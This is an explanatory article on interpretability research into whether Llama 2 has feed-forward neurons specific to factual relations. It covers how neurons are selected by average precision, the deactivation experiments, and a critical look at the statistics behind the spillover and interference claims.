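# Neuron versatility in language models: why deactivating neurons for one factual relation can hurt others

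## Facts, relations and neurons in a language model

A language model such as Meta's Llama 2 can answer many factual questions from its weights, without looking anything up. Interpretability researchers try to work out which of the model's internal units a given kind of answer depends on. One common test is to pick some units, force their output to zero and see which answers go wrong. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this to 3,000 units they had selected for one kind of fact, which sport a person plays. The model also got worse at naming the position an athlete plays.

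Their hypothesis for results like this one is *neuron versatility*, the idea that some units serve several kinds of fact, so removing them to target one kind also damages the others. To judge this hypothesis, it helps to know exactly what the experimenters switched off, which is less obvious than the word "neuron" suggests.

### Facts as triples

Researchers in this area write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (NVIDIA, company_ceo, Jensen Huang). Many facts can share a relation, as triples linking other companies to their CEOs do here. Researchers can therefore study a relation apart from any single fact by collecting many triples that have only that relation in common. Whatever the model does in all of them is a candidate for how it handles the relation.

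Liu and colleagues test whether a model has a fact by giving it the subject and the relation and letting it supply the object. For the NVIDIA triple, the prompt is "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:". The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They stop it after two tokens and count the answer as correct if both match the first two tokens of the object. Accuracy is the share of answers that pass this test. An answer that began "It is Jensen" would fail, and deactivating neurons would lower accuracy whether it removed the fact or only disrupted the format of the answer.

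### Inside the feed-forward layer

Llama 2 is a transformer, a stack of similar blocks. The version with 7 billion parameters has 32 blocks and carries a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token from the first block to the last. Researchers call this vector the residual stream because each block adds to it rather than replacing it. In each block, attention and then a feed-forward layer add to the vector. Attention moves information between tokens, for example from "NVIDIA" to the position where the answer has to appear. The feed-forward layer works on each token's vector separately, and researchers have mostly searched for facts in this layer.

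Write $x$ for the vector as it enters the feed-forward layer, after a rescaling step. The layer does the following:

1. The gate projection multiplies $x$ by a weight matrix and produces 11,008 numbers, $g = xW_{gate}$.
2. The up projection multiplies the same $x$ by a second matrix and produces another 11,008 numbers, $u = xW_{up}$.
3. The layer puts each $g_i$ through a fixed curve called Swish and multiplies the result by the matching $u_i$, which gives $h_i = \mathrm{Swish}(g_i)\cdot u_i$. Swish stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs, leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged, and is exactly zero at zero.
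4. The down projection multiplies $h$ by a third matrix and gets back to 4,096 numbers, $z = hW_{down}$.
5. The model adds $z$ to the residual stream.

This design, SwiGLU, comes from Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) is one paper that uses the names of the three projections. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but its design is still in use. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use it. This shared design does not establish that the experimental results carry over to those models.

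### Two meanings of "neuron"

Step 4 looks like one big matrix product, but one can also write it as a sum over the 11,008 entries of $h$:

$$z = \sum_i h_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_{down}$. Each hidden unit $i$ therefore has a gate vector and an up vector, which together determine how strongly it responds to the input, and an output vector $d_i$, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to that response. Most of the literature means this whole assembly when it speaks of a neuron. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), for example, defines a neuron by exactly these three weight vectors (its name for the up vector is "linear input"). By that definition the 7B model has 352,256 feed-forward neurons.

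Liu and colleagues define a neuron more broadly, as any single column of a weight matrix, which turns a vector into one number. In each layer, the gate and up projections have 11,008 neurons each and the down projection has 4,096, which makes 835,584 across 32 layers. They usually select 3,000 of these, or about 0.36%.

The effect of deactivating a column depends on which of the three sorts it is, though two of the sorts have the same effect. Suppose that for some token $g_i = 2$ and $u_i = 0.5$. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so $h_i$ is about 0.88 and the unit adds 0.88 times its output vector $d_i$ to the stream. Setting $g_i$ to zero makes Swish($g_i$) zero, so $h_i$ is zero. Setting $u_i$ to zero also makes $h_i$ zero. In both cases $d_i$ drops out of the sum, so the two interventions have identical effects on the rest of the model.

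The output $z_j$ of a down neuron, by contrast, is one coordinate of what the layer writes, and all 11,008 hidden units contribute to it. Zeroing $z_j$ removes only this layer's contribution to coordinate $j$ of the residual stream. The hidden units stay active and still write to the other 4,095 coordinates. Coordinate $j$ keeps what earlier blocks and this block's attention wrote there, and later blocks can still add to it.

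Deactivating 3,000 neurons may silence fewer than 3,000 hidden units, because the gate and up outputs of one unit can both be among them. Counts of shared neurons can also understate the overlap between two relations. If one relation's list contains a unit's gate output and the other's contains its up output, the lists share no neuron there, but deactivating either output silences the unit.

The definition also helps with an odd finding in the appendix of the study. When Liu and colleagues drew all 3,000 neurons from the gate projection, the results resembled those of their main setup. When they drew them all from the up projection, the deactivations did little to most relations. Zeroing a gate output and zeroing the up output of the same unit come to the same thing, so the difference cannot lie in the intervention. The two rankings must have selected different units. (Down neurons alone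 gave no consistent damage to the relation they were selected for.)

### From key-value memories to neurons for a relation

The reason for looking in feed-forward layers goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They studied the older, ungated layer, $FF(x) = f(xK^{\top})V$, in which each hidden unit has one input vector and one output vector. They call the input vector a key, because it determines which texts activate the unit, and the output vector a value, because it is what the unit then contributes. In a 16-layer model, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 units, collected the 25 text beginnings that activated each one most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every unit, and 3.6 on average. One unit in layer 10 responded to phrases such as "He was also a part of the Indian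 delegation" and to a line about *Toy Story* being among the top ten in a list of films. The students labelled this pattern a "part of" relation.

So the first study found something like a relation neuron, though the evidence was only 25 snippets and one annotator. The same paper gives a reason not to expect one unit per fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every unit in it.

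Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went after individual facts. Their model was BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks, and their prompts were sentences like "The capital of Ireland is __". To score a hidden unit they moved its activation in steps from zero up to its actual value $\bar{w}$ and accumulated the effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

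$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

They then kept the units that scored high on most of several differently worded prompts for the same fact, and called them knowledge neurons. The average was 4.13 per fact, but this figure is not very informative because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average fell between two and five. The effect of changing these neurons is more informative. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%.

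Two facts with the same relation had 1.23 knowledge neurons in common on average, while two facts with different relations had 0.09, which suggests that these neurons are tied to relations. But the overlap depends heavily on how one selects the neurons. When Dai and colleagues took the most active units instead, facts from different relations had 1.92 out of about four in common. Zeroing those units reduced the probability of the correct answer by only 1.5%, so units can be active across relations and still have little effect on the model's answers.

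They also tried to erase whole relations by taking the 20 units that turned up most often among a relation's facts and setting their output vectors to zero, which silences them. Perplexity, a measure that rises as the model gives less probability to the right answer, rose by between 37% and 141% on the four relations they erased. It rose by between 1% and 10% on all other relations combined, but this pooled figure would hide a heavy loss on one neighbouring relation, which is the possibility at issue here.

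Liu and colleagues asked whether each fact has its own neurons or whether some neurons handle the relation itself, regardless of the subject. They looked for neurons whose output separates prompts about one relation from prompts about others, then deactivated them and tested the model on entities that had not been used in the selection. At about the same time, Song, He and colleagues (2024) asked a similar question about whole tasks in *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*

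### What later work has changed

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call the thesis "at best, an oversimplification". They applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar and found that it works just as well there. The method identified the same BERT neuron for every tested pairing of "these" or "those" with a plural noun, and silencing that neuron made plural words less probable. It also made "scattered" less probable, a word that often precedes plurals but doesn't have to, which suggests that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together. The changes in probability flipped at most 5.2% of the model's choices.

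Part of this criticism does not apply to the accuracy measure Liu and colleagues use, because accuracy changes only when the model's answer does. They change answers by deactivating about 700 times as many neurons as Dai and colleagues did per fact, though in a much larger model and with the wider definition of a neuron.

*Knowledge Localization* (2024) adds that many facts have no fixed set of knowledge neurons, and proposes that the neurons depend on the query rather than the fact. It also criticizes earlier work for neglecting attention. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva and a different group of co-authors had already found that the model first builds up a rich representation of the subject, and that attention then extracts the requested attribute from it. When they replaced this representation with an early, unenriched version,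 the extraction rate fell by up to 50%.

*Relation Also Knows* (2025) argues that standard accounts of recall focus on the subject and leave out the relation. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained simple classifiers to distinguish relations using the model's internal signals. They found that the contributions of individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) were comparatively strong features. A search limited to feed-forward layers will therefore find at most part of what the model uses to handle a relation.

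The newest revision is *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* by Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the 2025 study. They report that the number of relevant neurons varies by relation, which counts against using 3,000 for all of them, and that the choice of internal signal affects which neurons one finds. They still see entanglement between relations, and say that overlapping subjects do not explain it.

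### Terms for the experiments

*Deactivation* means setting a neuron's output to zero while the model runs, without changing the weights. Other papers call this zero ablation. *Spillover* is the change in accuracy on one relation from deactivating another relation's neurons. Liu and colleagues report losses as a share of the original accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a 25% drop.

Spillover is a measured effect, and *neuron versatility* is one hypothesis about what causes harmful spillover. Under this hypothesis, some neurons serve several relations or several languages, so deactivating them lowers accuracy on all of these. *Neuron interference* is spillover in the opposite direction, where deactivating one relation's neurons improves accuracy on another.

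*Neuron cumulativity* is the hypothesis that many neurons jointly support a relation, so that deactivating more of those neurons makes more of the relation's facts fail. Liu and colleagues emphasized the growing number of failures in their February 2025 preprint, but in the version for the EMNLP conference that November, they say that no single neuron fully encodes a fact. A falling accuracy curve can support the first claim without supporting the second, because deactivating more neurons would make more facts fail even if every fact had its own neuron.

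## How neurons are assigned to a relation

Versatility, interference and cumulativity are all claims about lists of neurons. In their February 2025 preprint, Liu and colleagues make one list of 3,000 neurons for each relation. Their procedure ranks neurons by how well each one separates the relation's prompts from the rest, and does not check whether the neurons help the model answer correctly.

### Twelve relations and their prompts

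The facts come from a dataset that Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. The dataset has 25 relations, and Liu and colleagues kept the 12 with more than 300 facts each.

| Relation | Dataset label | Example | English templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's chief executive | company_ceo | Panasonic Corporation → Kazuhiro Tsuga | 2 |
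| The city of a company's headquarters | company_hq | Cadillac → Detroit | 2 (printed with identical wording) |
| The continent a landmark is on | landmark_continent | Elbe → Europe | 1 |
| The country a landmark is in | landmark_country | Namba Station → Japan | 1 |
| A person's father | person_father | Ronald Reagan → Jack Reagan | 1 |
| A person's mother | person_mother | Demi Moore → Virginia King | 1 |
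| A person's occupation | person_occupation | Martin Burrell → politician | 2 |
| The instrument a person plays | person_plays_instrument | Anson Funderburgh → guitar | 1 |
| The sport a person plays | person_pro_sport | Frédéric Piquionne → soccer | 1 |
| The position an athlete plays | person_sport_position | Ju Yingzhi → midfielder | 2 |
| The company behind a product | product_company | Jeep Grand Cherokee → Chrysler | 2 |
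| The constellation a star belongs to | star_constellation | 50 Persei E → Perseus | 1 |

For each relation, the researchers set aside 50 randomly chosen facts for testing. They turned the remaining facts into prompts, ran the model on them and discarded the prompts it answered wrongly. They reasoned that neurons that help with a relation should be active when the model answers correctly. Because the 7B and 13B models make different mistakes, the prompts used to select neurons for a relation can differ between them. Both models are tested on the same facts, including the ones they get wrong.

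The surviving prompts are the positive examples for the relation. For negative examples, the researchers drew four times as many prompts at random from the other 11 relations. In preliminary runs they repeated the draw with different random seeds, and the selected neurons changed little.

No subject in a relation's test prompts appears in its selection prompts, so neurons tied to particular people or companies cannot explain a loss of accuracy on the test. The two sets must share some answers, however, although Liu and colleagues write that they share no entities at all. The continent relation has more than 300 facts and at most seven possible answers, so the same continents must come up in both selection and testing. A neuron that helps the model produce the word "Europe" could therefore rank high, and deactivating it could lower accuracy on the test, even if it has no role in the relation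 itself.

Most pairs of relations have no subjects in common, and the rest share fewer than 11, except for father and mother, which share many celebrities.

### From activations to a score

The scoring method comes from *Self-Conditioning Pre-trained Language Models* (Suau Cuadros, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2022). It is used to find neurons that are active on one group of sentences but not on another. In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024), Kojima, Okimura and colleagues applied it to sentences in different languages and found language-specific neurons. Liu and colleagues grouped sentences by relation instead of language.

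A neuron produces one output for every token of a prompt, and the method needs a single number per prompt. Following Kojima and colleagues, they take the average. For neuron $m$ and a prompt $j$ with $T$ tokens,

$$o^{m,j} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T} o^{m,j,n}$$

where $o^{m,j,n}$ is the neuron's output at token $n$. The average leaves out padding, the filler tokens that make all prompts in a batch equally long.

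They then treat the neuron as a crude classifier. Pick a threshold, and guess that every prompt with an average above it is about the target relation. *Precision* is the share of these guesses that are right. *Recall* is the share of the relation's prompts that end up above the threshold. Lowering the threshold step by step traces out a curve of precision against recall, and the area under this curve is the neuron's *average precision*. One usual way to compute it is to sort all the prompts by the neuron's output, highest first, and take

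$$AP = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{i}{k_i}$$

where $P$ is the number of positive prompts and $k_i$ is the position of the $i$-th positive prompt in the sorted list. If there are only two positive prompts and they come first and third, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83.

### What earns a high score

Suppose a relation has 100 positive prompts and 400 negative ones, with about 36 negatives from each of the other 11 relations. A neuron scores 1 if its output is higher on every positive prompt than on any negative one. If its output doesn't depend on the relation, about one in five of the prompts above any threshold will be positive, and it scores about 0.20.

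Now take a neuron that fires equally on the target relation and on one other relation, and less on the remaining ten. The 100 positive prompts share the top of the list with 36 negatives, so the score is about 100/136, or 0.73. For a neuron that fires equally on the target and $k$ other relations, the same calculation gives

$$AP \approx \frac{100}{100 + \frac{400}{11}k} = \frac{11}{11+4k}$$

which is 0.58 for two other relations, 0.35 for five and 0.20 for all eleven.

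A neuron shared between relations therefore ranks lower, but it can still be selected. A neuron that serves two relations equally scores 0.73 for both, and it gets onto both lists if fewer than 3,000 neurons score higher for each relation. But a neuron that the model needs equally for all 12 relations gets the same score as noise. The lists can include neurons shared by a few relations, which the versatility hypothesis requires. They are unlikely to include neurons that the model uses for every kind of question, even though deactivating those neurons might do the most harm.

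The calculation assumed that the neuron fires equally on both relations. Average precision depends only on the order of the prompts, so a small but consistent difference changes the result a lot. For example, a neuron might be very active whenever a prompt concerns sport, but always slightly more active for "which sport" than for "which position". Its score for the sport relation is 1. For the position relation, the 36 sport prompts among the negatives all rank ahead of the 100 positive prompts, and the score falls to about 0.52. This neuron could be important for both relations and still be classed as specific to only one. "Relation-specific" here means that the neuron's output is a good indicator of the relation, which is a weaker claim than that the neuron is used only for that relation.

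The scores also depend on the mix of relations. Six of the 12 are about people, two about companies, two about landmarks, one about products and one about stars. A neuron that responds to the kind of subject, regardless of the question, can therefore score very differently across relations. One that responds to people fires on the father relation and five others, so it scores only 0.35 for the father relation. One that responds to companies scores 0.73 for the chief-executive relation. One that responds to star names like "50 Persei E" scores a perfect 1 for the constellation relation, because no other relation has stars as subjects. The negatives are therefore fairly effective at keeping neurons for "person" off the lists of the six person relations, but they don't keep neurons for "star" off the constellation list.

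### The cut-off and the layers

Liu and colleagues keep the 3,000 neurons with the highest average precision in each model. These make up 0.23% of the 1,310,720 feed-forward neurons in the 13B model and 0.36% of those in the smaller model. The researchers chose 3,000 because it seemed to cover the relevant neurons well without making the set too large.

The method selects the 3,000 top-ranked neurons for each of the 12 relations, whatever their scores. If only 500 neurons separate a relation well, most of the list is mediocre, and if 10,000 do, the list omits most of the good ones. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* challenges both this fixed number and the choice of internal signal.

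Most of the selected neurons are in the middle layers. The 7B model has 32 layers with the same number of feed-forward neurons in each, so a random selection of 3,000 would put about 94 in each layer. In the 13B model, the selected neurons are also mostly in the middle layers, except for the mother relation.

Kojima and colleagues used the same kind of scoring to find language-specific neurons, but most of those were in the first few and last few layers, so the scoring evidently does not always favour the middle layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first and last layers mainly handle surface features of the text, and that the model has to combine information about words and syntax before it can represent a relation. They also point to earlier studies that extracted vectors with particular functions from middle layers.

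The neurons' location is also mild evidence that they do more than recognize words in the prompt, since simple word detectors would probably appear early in the network. The evidence is only mild because later layers still carry information about the words.

### Attention, gate, up and down neurons

By the same broad definition of a neuron, the 7B model also has 524,288 neurons in its attention matrices. Liu and colleagues repeated the selection for the 7B model only, using five other pools of candidates and taking the top 3,000 each time.

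| Candidates | Number in the 7B model | Share selected | Damage to the relation itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward neurons (main setup) | 835,584 | 0.36% | Clearest |
| All neurons, attention included | 1,359,872 | 0.22% | Similar, less pronounced |
| Gate only | 352,256 | 0.85% | Similar, less pronounced |
| Up only | 352,256 | 0.85% | Little for most relations |
| Down only | 131,072 | 2.29% | Inconsistent |
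| Attention only | 524,288 | 0.57% | Inconsistent |

They explain the weak attention result by saying that different relations share the attention machinery, and that facts are stored mainly in the feed-forward layers. This result is compatible with Popovič and Färber's success in telling relations apart by attention heads, because the two methods use attention outputs differently. Popovič and Färber's classifiers can combine many numbers, each with its own weight, while the ranking scores each output separately and places high only those that separate the relation on their own. If attention spreads information about a relation over many outputs, a classifier can detect it even when no single output ranks high. Consistent with this, Popovič and Färber found that the accuracy of their classifiers correlated with how widely the signal was spread across heads.

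Because the up projection fails, Liu and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to consider it alone, but they do not say why the ranking picks such ineffective neurons there. The structure of the layer suggests a reason. In the product $h_i = \mathrm{Swish}(g_i)\cdot u_i$, a large positive gate output $g_i$ lets the up output $u_i$ through, whatever its value, but a large up output has little effect when $\mathrm{Swish}(g_i)$ is near zero. Suppose $u_i$ is 3 on every prompt about the target relation and lower on all others, which earns a perfect score, but $g_i$ is −6 on those same prompts. Then $h_i$ is about −0.04, and setting $u_i$ to zero changes almost nothing. Whether this accounts for most of the difference is untested. Ranking neurons by $h_i$ would avoid the problem, but $h_i$ is not the output of any of the three projections, so it was not a candidate.

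The researchers take the comparison as support for their main setup, because that setup caused the most visible damage to the target relation. By this standard, the best pool is the one that harms the target most, which is not necessarily the one that isolates it best. For a study of spillover, isolating the target matters at least as much as harming it.

### Correlation and template words

A high average precision shows that a neuron's output correlates with a relation, but not that the model uses that output. Dai and colleagues had already run into this problem with BERT, where silencing the most active units barely affected the answers. The deactivation experiments test for a causal effect, but only of the 3,000 neurons as a group. Accuracy could fall by the same amount if only 500 of them contributed to the drop.

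The ranking can also miss neurons that matter, because it puts high outputs first and the outputs of these projections can be negative. A down neuron whose output is strongly negative whenever the model handles the target relation ranks at the bottom. Setting it to zero might change the answer as much as silencing a neuron from the top.

Seven of the 12 relations, including the constellation relation, have a single English template, so every constellation prompt contains the phrase "is part of the constellation named". A neuron that responds only to the word "constellation" separates these prompts perfectly from the rest. The selection prompts give no way to tell it apart from a neuron that represents the relation, because none of them asks for a constellation in other words.

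Using a second template for each relation gives only limited protection against selecting neurons that respond to wording rather than to the relation. The two headquarters templates are identical as printed, both chief-executive templates contain "CEO", and both product templates contain "which company". The occupation templates differ most, with "works as a" in one and "By profession" in the other. Even there, a neuron that responds only to "profession" and varies at random otherwise would score about 0.67 if there were 100 positive prompts, split evenly between the two wordings, and 400 negative prompts. That is not far below the 0.73 of a neuron that serves two whole relations. Similar wording could also put the same neuron on the lists for two relations, since the father and mother templates differ by only one word.

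Averaging over tokens makes this worse. The model produces its answer from the last token of the prompt, but in a 12-token prompt that token has only a twelfth of the weight in the average. A neuron with an output of 6 at the last token and zero elsewhere has the same average, 0.5, as a neuron with an output of 0.5 at every token. Some tokens also cannot carry any information about the relation. In "Ronald Reagan's father is named?", the name comes first, and each token in Llama 2 can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A neuron's outputs at "Ronald Reagan" therefore depend only on the subject and would be the same if the question were about his mother or his job, but they still count towards the neuron's score for the relation.

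## What deactivation does to other relations

In the main experiment of their February 2025 preprint, Liu and colleagues set the outputs of one relation's 3,000 neurons to zero and test the model on the 50 held-out facts for each of the 12 relations. The outputs stay at zero while the model reads the prompt and while it writes its two-token answer. They then restore those neurons and repeat the test with the next relation's 3,000. They run the experiment on both the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

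Each model therefore yields 144 results. In 12 of them, the relation tested is the one whose neurons are deactivated. The other 132 are for ordered pairs of different relations, and only these are relevant to versatility and interference.

### The accuracy drop

For each pair, Liu and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{drop}(r_i, r_j) = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{r_i}^{\text{original}} - \mathrm{acc}_{r_i}^{\text{deactivated-}r_j}}{\mathrm{acc}_{r_i}^{\text{original}}}$$

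The first index, $r_i$, is the relation that is tested, and the second, $r_j$, is the relation whose neurons are switched off. For example, the drop for (position, sport) is the share of its accuracy that the position relation loses when the sport neurons are off. The drop for (sport, position) comes from a different run, with the position neurons off. A negative drop means that accuracy on the tested relation improved.

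Dividing by the original accuracy makes the same loss look larger when the original accuracy was low. Suppose a relation is tested with 50 questions, and a deactivation reduces the number of correct answers by four, or 8 percentage points. The relative drop is 10% if the model originally got 40 right, 40% if it got 10 right, and 80% if it got five right.

Dividing the drop by the starting accuracy is useful because a relation with an accuracy of 10% can't lose 20 points, so it would always look robust in absolute terms. But the most extreme values will tend to come from the relations the model knew least about, where each answer changes the result most. The scale is also asymmetric, since no drop can exceed 100%, while a relation that goes from five correct answers to 15 has a drop of −200%. A reader comparing two pairs should look at the starting accuracies as well as the drops.

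### Random neurons and the target relation

Zeroing any 3,000 neurons might hurt a model, so Liu and colleagues also zeroed 3,000 neurons chosen at random. Averaged over 10 random draws, accuracy stayed close to that of the intact model.

They made this comparison on two sets of prompts. The first consists of the prompts they had used to select the neurons, all of which the intact model had answered correctly. Accuracy on this set therefore starts at 100% and can only fall, so the random control is essential because any disturbance would look like damage. Deactivating the random neurons had little effect, but deactivating the relation's own neurons clearly reduced accuracy.

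The second set is the held-out facts, on which accuracy can rise or fall. Accuracy also fell notably here for most relations when their own neurons were deactivated, though only moderately for the product relation. Only the country relation in the 13B model fell to zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that relation-specific neurons exist.

The control shows that the choice of neurons matters, but it is less useful for explaining why. The selected neurons are mostly in the middle layers, while the random ones are spread over the whole network, so some of the difference could come from concentrating the damage in a few layers. A stricter control would draw random neurons from the same layers and projections in the same proportions, and with similar typical outputs.

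Averaging over the 10 random draws also hides variation that would help interpret the other 132 results. Each draw moves each relation's accuracy up or down a little, for reasons unrelated to meaning. With 10 draws, 12 relations and two models, there are 240 such changes, and their spread would give a baseline for judging spillover. If deactivating random neurons regularly shifts a relation by three or four answers, then a shift of four answers after deactivating another relation's neurons is unremarkable.

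### How much a 20% drop is worth

With 50 facts and one prompt per fact, each answer accounts for 2 percentage points of accuracy. If the model names the right headquarters for 20 of the 50 companies before a deactivation and for 16 after it, accuracy falls from 40% to 32%, a relative drop of 20%.

A net loss of four could mean, for example, that the model lost six correct answers and gained two it had previously got wrong. An exact paired test uses only these eight facts, because only their outcomes changed. If the deactivation had no tendency to help or harm, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. A split at least as lopsided as six to two, in either direction, would then occur in 74 of 256 cases, so $p \approx 0.29$ and the result is no reason to believe in spillover.

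The same calculation for other outcomes gives a sense of how big an effect has to be:

| Answers lost | Answers gained | Drop from 20 correct | Drop from 40 correct | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 20% | 10% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0 | 20% | 10% | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0 | 30% | 15% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 2 | 40% | 20% | 0.04 |
| 13 | 0 | 65% | 32.5% | 0.0002 |

Even in the most favourable case, where the model gains no correct answers, it must lose six for the result to pass the usual 5% significance threshold.

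The element of chance is in which 50 facts were drawn, since the same damaged model should give the same answers to the same prompts. The model lost four answers on these 50 facts, but another draw could give a different number. This matters for any claim that deactivating the sport neurons damages the position relation in general, and not just the model's answers about these particular athletes.

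Even if deactivation had no real effect on other relations, up to six or seven of the 132 pairs in each model would pass a 5% threshold. To keep the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, one could divide the threshold by 132 (the Bonferroni correction), which gives about 0.0004. A pair with no gains then needs 13 losses to pass. This standard is so strict that a real effect of moderate size would usually fail it, but anyone who picks out the interesting results from 132 pairs needs some correction of this sort. Liu and colleagues report no significance test for the pairs.

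For relations with two templates, 50 facts give 100 prompts if the researchers used both wordings in the test, so each prompt counts for one percentage point. The extra prompts do not double the evidence, because a model that knows an athlete's position will usually get both versions right.

### Relations that get worse

The clearest case of harmful spillover is from sport to position. Turning off the sport neurons has what Liu and colleagues call "a large effect" on naming an athlete's position in both models, but turning off the position neurons does not have a similar effect on naming the athlete's sport.

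This pair is more convincing than most because it appears in both models and would have seemed a likely candidate beforehand, so it is less likely to be a chance finding from searching through 132 numbers. The second model is not a fully independent test, though, because both models were tested on the same 50 athletes. If that sample happened to include many athletes whose positions are hard to recall, deactivation would easily disrupt both models on the same questions.

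The number of shared neurons cannot by itself explain why the damage runs in one direction, because the overlap between two lists is the same size whichever list one starts from. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model has to work out the sport before the position. However, a difference in starting accuracy could exaggerate the asymmetry. Losing five correct answers is a 12.5% drop for a relation that starts with 40 but a 50% drop for one that starts with 10. Raw counts would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

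Deactivating the father neurons lowers accuracy on mothers. This is perhaps the least surprising result in the study, but it is less well controlled than the others. The researchers excluded each relation's test subjects only from that relation's own selection prompts, and many celebrities appear in both the father and mother relations. The model might therefore be asked about Demi Moore's mother after losing neurons selected partly with a question about her father.

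Any single shared person probably adds little to this leak. A neuron that responds only to Demi Moore would respond to one father prompt among hundreds and score far too low to be selected. The leak would have to come from neurons that respond to broader traits many of the shared subjects have, such as being a film star. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* also provides evidence against shared subjects as a general explanation. Still, father and mother is the only pair with enough shared subjects to matter, so it is a poor choice for showing that two relations share neurons because of their meanings.

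More surprisingly, deactivating the constellation neurons also hurts the continent relation, again in both models. A model that can no longer properly answer "50 Persei E is part of the constellation named?" also gets worse at "Elbe is on the continent of?". Liu and colleagues give this as an example of damage between loosely related relations, and suggest that both involve an abstract notion of location.

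The link between the constellation and continent relations is important evidence that neurons are shared beyond close relatives. But nobody would have predicted this pair, and a search through the whole grid could turn up one like it by chance. Its appearance in both models strengthens the evidence, with the same reservation about shared test facts. If the common element is location, deactivating the constellation neurons should also hurt the country and headquarters relations, but Liu and colleagues mention only the continent relation.

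If the effect is real, at least some of the constellation neurons must produce output on prompts about the Elbe, because setting a neuron to zero changes nothing when its output is already zero. So these neurons can't all be simple detectors for star names or for the word "constellation".

Deactivating the neurons for the country relation strongly affects several other location-related relations in the 13B model, but not in the 7B model. The 13B model is also the only one of the two that loses the country relation itself entirely, so deactivating these neurons is unusually destructive there.

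Damage to several relations is better evidence than damage to one, because each relation is tested on its own 50 facts. An unlucky choice of landmarks for the continent test wouldn't affect which companies are chosen for the headquarters test. A general breakdown would probably also affect the relations for fathers and musical instruments, but Liu and colleagues single out the location relations. The neuron lists for these location relations also share many more neurons in the 13B model than in the 7B model, which fits the versatility hypothesis.

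Apart from this case, deactivating other relations' neurons hurts most relations less in the 13B model than in the 7B model. This may be because the researchers deactivated 3,000 neurons in each model, which is a smaller share of the 13B model. Matching the 7B model's share would have meant deactivating about 4,700, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the larger model keeps its relations more separate.

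The mother and occupation relations in the 13B model don't fit this trend, because they are sensitive to deactivations of other relations' neurons. When deactivating many different lists of neurons hurts one relation, the cause may well lie with that relation. Its facts might depend on neurons scattered across many lists, which would be versatility on a large scale. Or the model may have learned these facts so weakly that any targeted disturbance changes its answers. A low starting accuracy would then inflate the drops further. Comparing the two relations with each draw of the random control for the same model would be a first step towards distinguishing these explanations.

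Liu and colleagues find no consistent pattern across the two models, although both learned from the same data. They attribute this to differences in size and in the random initial weights. If they are right, a grid of spillovers describes only one trained model, and another model of the same family may have a different grid. Noise would also make the two grids differ, and with 50 facts per relation it is hard to tell how much of the difference is noise.

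### Relations that get better

Liu and colleagues explain neuron interference by proposing that some neurons for one relation "confuse" the model when it handles another, so deactivating them improves its performance on the second relation. They see the effect more in the 7B model and suggest that a smaller network has less room to keep relations separate.

The most striking example is the mother relation in the 7B model, which improves in five of the 11 cases where another relation's neurons are deactivated. Most of those five relations have little to do with mothers.

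Five improvements out of 11 is close to what one would see if there were no interference at all. If turning off unrelated neurons only slightly disturbed the model, a few answers that were barely right would become wrong, and a few that were barely wrong would become right. About half of the deactivations that changed the total number of correct answers would then increase it. If the model started with few correct answers, there would be more near misses that could become right, so improvements could be even more common.

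The five improvements also all come from the same 50 people, so they are not five separate confirmations. Suppose the 7B model almost gets three of the mothers' names right. Five different disturbances could each be enough to make it answer those three correctly, and the relation would improve all five times because of the same three facts. It would help to know how large the gains were and whether they came from the same people each time.

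Without the neurons for chief executives, both models get slightly better at naming the city of a company's headquarters, a closely related relation. This is only weak evidence of a real effect. If a quarter of the 132 pairs improved by chance in each model, independently, about eight pairs would improve in both. Both models were also tested on the same companies here, which makes chance agreement more likely.

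The country neurons interfere with the continent relation in the 7B model, where deactivating them improves accuracy on continents. Deactivating them in the 13B model lowers that accuracy, which Liu and colleagues take to mean that the larger model can use the country to help predict the continent.

Both could be true, since a small model might answer "Elbe is on the continent of?" with a country and stop doing so once its country neurons are off, while a larger model might rely on the country as a clue. But noise could also produce a change of sign between two models. The loss in the 13B model fits a wider pattern of damage to location relations, so the evidence for it is stronger than for the gain in the 7B model, which has no such support.

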